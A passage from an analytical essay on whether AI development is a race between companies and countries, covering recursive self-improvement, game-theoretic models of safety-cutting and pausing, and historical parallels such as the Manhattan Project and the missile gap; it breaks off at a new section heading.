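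Alexander uses the uncertainty about sudden progress to argue against people who dismiss safety worries but still want to beat China. If AI is an ordinary technology like the car, there is no need to hurry, because a country that falls behind can copy the leader. If AI might go from roughly human ability to godlike ability overnight, being first matters a great deal, but hurrying is also most likely to end in disaster, because nobody would have time to check that the AI still did what its makers wanted.

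The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which AI advances over some months, fast enough for a lead to matter in a war but slowly enough for developers to test each model. Alexander concedes that even an ordinary technology "might tip the balance of a badly timed war". He was also writing before GPT-5 came out, and reported that everyone he knew who expected a sudden takeoff also expected doom. But Aschenbrenner later expected very rapid progress and wanted to race partly for safety. The dilemma doesn't apply to Amodei either, because he takes both the speed and the danger seriously. Alexander himself makes an exception for people who have worked out how to align AI. He would want them to win if they couldn't persuade everyone else to adopt their solution.

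### Recursive self-improvement

The critics' historical examples have an obvious weakness, which is that AI is beginning to design its successors and no bomb or aeroplane ever did. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, warns that this would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a simple model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that helps to show why.

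Suppose that AIs do all the work of making computers faster, and that they run on those same computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Solomonoff's model doesn't include a rival, but suppose there is one who follows exactly the same path six months later. The table counts only completed doublings.

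| Months since the leader began | Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 36 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 42 | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| 45 | 16 | 4 | 4 times |
| 46.5 | 32 | 4 | 8 times |

The rival stays six months behind, but the leader's speed advantage keeps growing. If growth were steady, with speed doubling every six months, the leader would always be twice as fast.

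A small lead can become a lasting one only if, first, the gains compound faster than they leak, as the Mint columnist puts it. In the example, the leader pulls away only because each of its doublings takes less time than the last, while the rival's delay does not shrink. If the rival could copy each advance before the leader completed the next, it would never be more than about one doubling behind. A leader might slow the leaks by keeping its best models to itself, but that would not stop leaks through spies or departing employees.

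The gains must also outrun diminishing returns, since the easiest improvements usually come first. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback has to be. In simplified notation, AI progress keeps accelerating without any extra people or computing power if:

a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the percentage by which new improvements to algorithms speed up when existing algorithms are 1% better. The other two terms describe the help from AI. Algorithms that are 1% better raise the AI's ability by b%, and 1% more ability speeds up further improvements by c%. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a has been well below 1 because good ideas become harder to find. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.4 and b is 0.5. If c is 1, the total, a + b × c, is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If c is 1.4, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

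Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of where AI stood in September 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI models' ability. For progress to speed up without more researchers or chips, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is about 9% per point. Over ten points, research would have to become about four times as productive, but at the estimated rate it would become about 2.4 times as productive. They stress that the data are poor and that the gain has been rising. Progress can still speed up below the threshold while companies keep adding researchers and chips.

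The third requirement is that hardware and energy do not limit progress, but Arbel and Tokson expect that they will. They note that each roughly equal gain in a model's performance requires its developer to multiply the computing power, and they think the final limits will be factories and electricity. China may have the advantage there, since it is adding generating capacity quickly and leads in making solar panels. Arbel and Tokson therefore expect a competitor to catch up soon after its own systems begin to improve themselves.

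Ord adds a limit unrelated to resources, which he calls the generation time. This is the time between one improvement and the next that builds on it. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but a better way of training models takes months to develop, and a successor to EUV lithography would take decades. Ord doubts that AI can shrink these times towards zero. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate for a while, settle into a very fast but steady rate, and finally level off.

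In that case the leader's advantage would stop growing once the rate became steady, and would disappear after the leader reached the ceiling. If the leader in the table stopped at a speed of 32, the rival would get there six months later. But the advantage could be huge in the meantime. At a steady rate of one doubling a month, a six-month lead would be worth six doublings, or a factor of 64. A country that faces such a gap for half a year may not be reassured that it will catch up soon.

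Recursive self-improvement is therefore a better argument for a dangerous interval than for a finish line. To turn the interval into lasting dominance, the leader would still have to act against its rival before the gap closed, for example by disarming it or stopping its research. That raises again the prospect of Arbel and Tokson's war of domination, and the question of whether even a very advanced AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. The interval may also never come. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

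### How a false belief could start a race

In a security dilemma, each government mistakes the other's defensive steps for threats, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a confrontation. This mistake is easy to make with AI because the same model can defend a network or attack one. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its ability are often wrong, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead.

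The dispute over chips may be an example. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to keep its lead. China then limited its own exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its semiconductor industry. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, sees a feedback loop in which each country's measures justify the other's. The loop explains only part of this, though. The fund was China's third in a decade, so China also had its own reasons for wanting a chip industry.

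Arbel and Tokson think the race metaphor is a "hyperstition", a term they borrow for a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had already discussed this worry in a 2018 conference paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which considered the dangers of talking about a race as well as those of a real one. A government that believes such talk may respond to a lead that does not exist, as the United States did during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

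Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls the story dangerous because it distorts reality and could become self-fulfilling.

Transformer gives examples of how the story of an AI race has served American companies. In 2017 Altman reportedly asked for billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI, saying it had to keep up with a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One of the intelligence officials he spoke to concluded that this was a sales pitch. The article also reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the opening of Washington's AI Action Plan had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's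 co-authors wrote the article, so it isn't independent support for his view.

The race story may be true even if the people telling it have a motive, and the critics' own evidence weakens the claim that it is self-fulfilling. Transformer dates the American alarm to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That ambition was real, although it was not a plan for superintelligence. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China is still not racing to AGI, years of American talk about a race have not yet provoked it into doing so. Rendall and colleagues make the more careful claim that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. This prediction is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that it has come true.

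### Three claims that people run together

"AI is not a race" can mean that the metaphor is false, that it is harmful, or that there is no rivalry. Critics mostly defend the first two claims.

| Critic | Is the metaphor false? | Does it do harm? | Is there no rivalry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbel and Tokson | Yes | Yes, chiefly to safety | No, a lead is worth having |
| Mint | Yes | Yes, it wastes public money and sidelines regulators | No, some competitors do race each other |
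| Astral Codex Ten | Yes, unless progress is sudden | Partly, people use it to dismiss alignment | No, countries compete over many technologies |
| Werner | Partly, a lasting American lead is doubtful | Yes, it provokes China | No, a rival's advantage would be dangerous |

Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects the third claim as well. In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke write that competition between the two countries is "inevitable for now". They also say that a race to AGI is under way, but that it is between American companies. None of these critics denies that China is a serious rival, so pointing this out does not answer them.

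Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, also distinguishes between people who are racing and a situation that rewards racing. In her example, chess champions play fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for draughts, so playing chess is a poor way to win. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines rival cities dragging wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether they contain treasure or enemy soldiers, each city afraid that another will get its horse inside first.

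Developers cite the race to justify imposing risks on everyone else and not trying to reach an agreement. Grace argues that both excuses work only if speed is in the racer's own interest, and that the speed of the others doesn't show this. Her Trojan horse comparison is most convincing when the danger is loss of control, because the horse harms the city that lets it in. It is less convincing for weapons that obey their owners, because a city that knew its horse was full of loyal soldiers would have a selfish reason to hurry.

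## What mathematical models of AI races show

Whether a competitor gains by hurrying depends partly on what the others do. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. A modeller writes down what each competitor can do and how much it values each outcome, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for every competitor. A modeller can prove that certain assumptions lead to a dangerous race, but the proof isn't evidence that those assumptions are true of OpenAI or China.

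### Cutting safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety.

- Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI.
- That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
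- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams.

Enmity, e, plays the same role as L in the break-even calculation, except that every team feels it towards every other. At e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it does not mind who wins. When μ is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that cutting safety gains them little, but when it is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more skilful one.

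Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams face the same choice, so they pick the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth s × e to the team. The AI works with probability s in either case, and the team values its own success e more than a rival's.
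3. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ.
4. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives:

s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1). The risk of disaster is then 1 − (μ × n)/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) for μ below en − e + 1. If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is larger than e. The risk is then 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) for μ no larger than e, and a longer formula covers larger values. The table gives the risk of disaster for μ = 1.

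| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own capability. Cutting safety hurts a team only if it wins, so a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by it. With two teams and full enmity, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. The strongest possible team (x = 1) therefore chooses 0.5, the same level every team would choose if none knew its own capability, and all weaker teams choose less.

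When the teams know everything about each other, the leader's safety level depends on what the runner-up would do to win. Suppose their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.7. At full enmity, the runner-up would drop all its precautions to win, so the leader can win with a safety level of at most 0.1. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.2. To beat that, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.1, which would give it a 10% chance of a success worth 1. Letting the leader win is just as good for the runner-up, because it gives a 20% chance of an outcome worth 0.5.

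This result gives some support to Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who want a lead so that there is time for safety. In the model, a bigger lead results in more safety. But the teams get their leads by chance, whereas in Aschenbrenner's account the United States has to race to get one. The teams in the model also all have the same values, so it can't represent the claim that one competitor would be a better guardian than another.

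Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity, for example by building trust or merging projects. In the table, halving enmity makes two uninformed teams completely safe, but informed teams still face a risk of about 42% or 56%. In 2013 they could reasonably say that researchers were almost ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Companies now test each other's released models, so the last two columns, for informed teams, are probably the better guide.

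Extra teams usually raise the risk as well, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is fairly high. A larger field is then less likely to have a weak, reckless winner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In this model, mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor could help in some circumstances.

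### Whether a rival will notice and follow

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't react to each other. Real companies can, and some of their leaders say they would slow down if everyone did. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause that every competitor joined, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount the exchange and try to work out what makes such a pause difficult.

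In one economic model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on the more advanced technology. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in equilibrium the race ends no later than the point where the risk of another step outweighs the profit. Suppose the next small step would raise a firm's profits by 3% but carries a 4% risk of disaster. A firm whose rival had already stopped would stop too. The rival can predict this, so it can stop first without fear of falling behind. That point is still later than the two firms would choose together, because each ignores the profit that its progress takes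 from the other.

Slow news can break this logic. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and meanwhile the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium, although others in which both firms stop still exist. In a simplified version with constant rates, this happens when the delay is longer than:

(λ − α + β)/(rα)

Here λ is the rate at which disaster strikes during the race, α is the growth in profits from a firm's own progress, β is the loss from its rival's progress, and r is the rate at which the firm discounts the future. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, λ is 1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and r is 0.1, so the limit is 15 units of time. Disaster would arrive after one unit on average, so news would have to be extremely slow to sustain an endless race by itself in this example.

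Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops racing. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium is an endless race, even between two firms that are both willing to stop. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing for ever are both equilibria. With high trust, the chance that two willing firms race for ever has an upper limit, which falls quickly as trust grows.

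With the same numbers and an average delay of two units, trust is low if each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9%, and high if each puts it above about 17%. If each puts it at 50%, two willing firms race forever at most about 4% of the time. The thresholds are so low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing on, so it makes sense for a firm to take a chance on a rival it mostly distrusts.

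Faster news can also do harm when trust is limited. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, the firms can stop together. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile if the delay is below about 0.56 units, because a willing rival will follow so soon.

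### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei wants companies to slow down rather than stop for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Danger arises only if the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, so the firms can avoid disaster by pacing, which means advancing at speed g.

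Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g. As before, α and β measure how a firm's profits respond to its own progress and to its rival's. If both firms race, each gains extra profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If only one races, it gains (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress does no additional harm to its profits. The outcome depends on how these two gains compare with the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes during a race.

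| Hazard | What can be an equilibrium | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing by both firms throughout | Above 1 |

The middle row matches what Hassabis and Amodei describe. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level with each other each earn 0.40 in discounted profits, relative to their starting profit, if both pace forever, and about 0.345 if both race. But a firm can't get the better result by slowing down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm with a small lead would earn about 0.345 if it raced from the start, but about 0.340 if it slowed until a racing rival caught up and then resumed racing.

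Pacing can hold in the middle row if each firm threatens to race for ever once the other stops pacing. Faster safety research helps because it reduces what a firm gains by racing. Patience also helps if the hazard grows during the race, since a patient firm gives more weight to later danger.

In the top row, a "low" hazard is one that is low compared with the firms' profits. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose only their own future earnings in a disaster, so they could rationally accept a risk that everyone else would find intolerable. The model therefore can't justify racing from the public's point of view. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they counted some of the public's losses.

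A much simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three regions. Two developers each choose to work safely or unsafely throughout. If both are safe, each earns 59 points. If only one is unsafe, it earns 121.6 points but loses everything with some probability p, so switching from safe to unsafe work against a safe rival raises a developer's expected score only if p is below about 51%. If both are unsafe, each expects 68 × (1 − p) points. A developer that switches to safe work against an unsafe rival earns 5.4, which is an improvement only if p is above about 92%. Between those two values of p, each developer does best by copying the other.

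Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Companies have unreleased AI models, so in another version of Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm's progress becomes visible only after a fixed delay. A firm can race during the delay and build a lead before its rival responds. Pacing fails at low hazards whatever the delay, can survive any delay at high hazards, and in between survives only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers in the table and a constant hazard, the longest delay that pacing survives is about 0.2 units of time at a hazard of 0.7 and about 0.6 at a hazard of 0.9.

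Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company, such as staff from the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay. This is a good argument for the first of Amodei's three steps, but only if rivals learn what the evaluators find, because an evaluator who must keep a company's progress secret doesn't help its competitors to trust it.

### What a common rule would change

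These models show the direction of the incentives but not the size of their effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts numbers on a race between three companies. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on improving its models. Arriving early helps a company win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of the three destroys the value of all three companies.

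The main inputs are judgements about a scenario rather than estimates from data. Gan takes three companies, an 18-month race and a 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also sets the racing companies' research share at 50% and adjusts the strength of commercial competition until they would choose that share. He then uses the model to calculate what they would do under other conditions.

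Gan's central question is how much danger a month's delay must remove before a company accepts it. He measures danger as a hazard that adds up over time, so that a total of 0.12 means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A racing company accepts the delay only if it reduces the total by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount on future earnings, which Gan sets at 0.25%. The first term multiplies r by N because each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The second term is the loss in a company's odds of winning, which depends on κ, how much an earlier arrival improves those odds, and π, the prize's share of the industry's value. With κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the total is 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. If a rule bound all three companies, their relative positions would stay the same and the industry would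 count the whole danger. It would then accept any month of delay that reduced the danger by at least 0.0025, a threshold 33 times lower.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on improving models | Length in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| A common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
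| Two companies race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The 69 months under a common rule would be close to a halt, since the companies would spend less than a thousandth of their computing power on improving their models. Progress would continue only because that computing power doubles every six months. Amodei's slowdown of a year or two is closer to the row with a 12-month limit, where the chance of catastrophe is still almost half.

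The contest and companies' failure to count all the danger they add reinforce each other, so there is no single correct figure for the contest's share of the difference. The share depends on which cause is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

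The model partly supports companies' claim that they can't slow down alone. When one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point reduction is large, but it is only 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. If the prize were smaller compared with the rest of a company's value, however, the other two would speed up if one company slowed down slightly.

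Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September. He concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much by arriving earlier. The accord could make the race less dangerous by getting companies to do more safety work. If they all raised the share of their computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, they would also race harder, but the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to about 4%.

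This conclusion follows almost directly from how Gan models the agreement. In his model, an auditor can change how much safety work a company does but can't delay a training run. If real auditors could delay training runs, the agreement would slow the companies they audited. Gan acknowledges he does not model the monitoring itself.

The figures also depend on the assumption that safety knowledge builds up over time. If it doesn't, a slower race only exposes the world to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down. The assumption is plausible, and Amodei shares it when he says that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. But the model's rate of learning is based on another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that strict safety reviews would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

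The model can't reproduce the assumed race if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because the companies would then spend more than half their computing power on research even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, but they don't assume a race at full speed, which should make the risk higher.

### Why the models disagree about openness

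Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information makes a race more dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a more recent model of two countries that can race or pause, repeats their warning. Fudenberg and Koh mostly favour transparency, and Gan finds that complete openness would slow companies down as much as a common rule would. These results are compatible because the competitors learn different things in the different models.

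| Model | What competitors learn | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How capable each team is | Raises it |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether a rival has stopped | Usually lowers it, but can raise it when trust is limited |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | How advanced a rival's unreleased models are | Lowers it at intermediate hazards |
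| Gan | How to build what a rival has built | Lowers it |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that learns its rival is close behind can only respond by cutting safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also base their restraint on what they see, so news of a rival's progress helps them keep to a deal. Their model seems closer to the position of companies that compete for years. The older model's result still applies to a final sprint, when no time is left to punish a rival that cheats.

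Openness in Gan's model goes much further, because every company publishes each discovery at once. All the companies then work from the same knowledge and finish together, so hurrying can't improve anyone's odds. Because each company's research advances the whole industry and brings its dangers closer, each also has a reason to take into account all the danger it adds. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and either gives them a reason to race again. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published work without being bound by any rules.

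### The attackers are missing

All these models concern disasters caused by the developers' own systems. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, only the winning AI can cause a disaster. Gan interprets the danger as misalignment, and in *Racing to Ruin* the danger "comes from developing the technology, not from using it". None of the models includes a criminal who misuses a company's service or an army that copies a rival's AI, so they are much better evidence about loss of control than about weaponisation.

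*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* comes closest to modelling weaponised AI, because its safety threshold can represent how well institutions are prepared, and its danger can represent the chance that attackers use a capability before defenders are ready. But the danger depends only on the leading firm's capability, so a hundred freely downloadable copies of a slightly older AI system would add nothing to it, although they might be just what an attacker needs.

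*Against Racing to AGI* treats theft as a way for the leader to lose its advantage. In its payoff table, a country that races alone gets 3 units, the same as when neither country races. The lack of extra benefit is a reason not to race, but the table does not count the harm a thief could do with a stolen model.

Misuse could change several of the results. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can end the danger by stopping, but attackers can keep using an AI model long after its developer stops work. In the conclusion of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a danger that persists in this way. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the danger, so a severe but steady danger would not stop the race. It could even prolong the race, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less to protect. Fudenberg and Koh also suggest that if the second firm's technology is nearly as dangerous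 as the leader's, a firm that stops makes the race safer for the other, which may then continue longer.

The case for openness would weaken most. Publishing every discovery slows the companies in Gan's model because none of them can keep an advantage, but it would also give each discovery to anyone who wanted to build a weapon.

A mathematical model of misuse would also need to include a timetable for defence. Suppose a freely downloadable copy of a dangerous AI model appears 12 months after the original, and defenders need 18 months to repair the software it can attack. If they can't start until the original exists, they are exposed for six months after the copy appears, regardless of when the original arrives. But if they can start today, they lose a month of preparation for every month that racing brings the copy forward.

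## What earlier arms races show

Modellers choose what each competitor in a race knows about the others, but real governments have to guess. Declassified records show that they often guess badly. The United States overestimated Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb and the number of Soviet missiles. It also underestimated the Soviet Union, which built an atomic bomb years earlier than expected and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

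### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which a congressional commission held up in 2024 as a model for AI, began because physicists feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German physicists knew as much as he did and might have started earlier.

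Compton was right about what the Germans knew, but they did not act on it as he expected. Around the time the Americans moved from research to production, German officials decided that they could not spare the immense effort a bomb would take, and that nobody else was likely to build one either. They kept only a modest programme of reactor research.

British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German atomic programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but he would not rely on reports that had merely failed to find one. Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe. The US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit,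 on the papers his team found in Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American test. The papers proved that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research.

The work went on anyway. Groves thought even a small chance of a German bomb was intolerable, so hardly any evidence short of Germany's defeat could have satisfied him. The project had also acquired another target, Japan. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, discussed with President Roosevelt how the project's emphasis would change if they planned to use the bomb there. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb.

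*Are you really in a race?*, an essay for people who worry about AI, argues that the Manhattan Project was based on a mistake. That is a fair criticism of the project in late 1944, but it is harsh on the scientists of 1942, because the United States and Germany had been at a similar stage until then and ignoring a real German bomb would have been catastrophic. A better criticism is that the project's leaders had no plan to stop if their fear turned out to be false. AI developers who cite a rival to justify their work could avoid the same failure by deciding in advance what evidence about the rival would change their minds.

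Being first gave the United States two atomic bombs to drop on Japan, which surrendered within days, and a monopoly that lasted until 1949. The monopoly did not persuade the Soviet Union to accept the American plan for international control of atomic energy, and it did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia or the blockade of West Berlin. It may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but nobody can show that Stalin would otherwise have ordered one. To turn the monopoly into lasting dominance, the United States would have had to threaten or fight another great war, and in 1947 it had only about a dozen bombs.

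The American monopoly on the bomb was also shorter than Washington had expected. In a University of Maryland dissertation, Houghton writes that American officials, scientists and soldiers had agreed on 1953 as the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, but it came almost four years sooner. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project had sent home details of the American design. So a project begun to beat Germany to the bomb probably helped the Soviet Union get one earlier.

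### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, traces the alarm to 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and then launched the first two satellites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts had accepted this as fact.

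The table compares the forecast that the American intelligence agencies adopted in February 1960 with the number of Soviet launchers that they later established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Soviet Union decided to deploy very few of its first ICBMs because the missile was hard to handle and could not hold its fuel for long, and a better one was in development. Soviet engineers kept testing the first missile, however, so American analysts reasonably assumed that the army would deploy it widely.

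By April 1960 American analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. This puzzled the CIA's missile specialists. Spy planes had not photographed the whole country, which could explain the missing sites, but a large programme would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, and somebody should have noticed them. The Air Force concluded that American intelligence was missing the evidence. Like Groves, its officers had set a standard of proof that hardly any search could meet.

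The forecasts also matched the interests of the people making them. In August 1960 the Air Force, which would operate America's own ICBMs, predicted that the Soviet Union would have 700 launchers by mid-1963. The director of the CIA predicted 400, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for funding, predicted 200. Even the lowest forecast was more than double the actual number. According to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a declassified memoir, newspapers at the time were reporting that the Soviet Union had hundreds of launchers and the United States had none. John Kennedy made the gap an issue in that year's presidential election.

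In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that was on its way to photograph several suspected sites. This ended such flights over the country, but satellites soon replaced them. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, also told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. In September 1961 a new estimate, published in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lowered the count of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force still dissented. The estimate forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

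By then the United States was building up its own missile force, and it continued after the gap had disappeared, eventually deploying 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet force grew too, reaching 205 to 235 operational launchers in mid-1964, according to a later estimate from the Office of the Historian. The American build-up may have encouraged this growth but did not start it, since the Soviet Union had probably begun urgent work on its second generation of ICBMs in about 1958.

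Some defence analysts doubt that the United States and the Soviet Union were mainly reacting to each other. An article in War on the Rocks discusses Cold War studies prompted by concern that this assumption of mutual reaction had misled American policy. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's finding that the United States did not instigate the arms race. The missile gap partly supports these doubts, because the Americans were reacting to their own estimates, which rivalry between the armed services had helped to inflate. This is a worry for AI, because a rival cannot slow a country down by holding back if that country is responding mostly to its own forecasts.

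*Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) includes AI in its list of supposed new races. Its introduction warns against what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls "suboptimal arming", a build-up poorly suited to the dangers a country really faces.

### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

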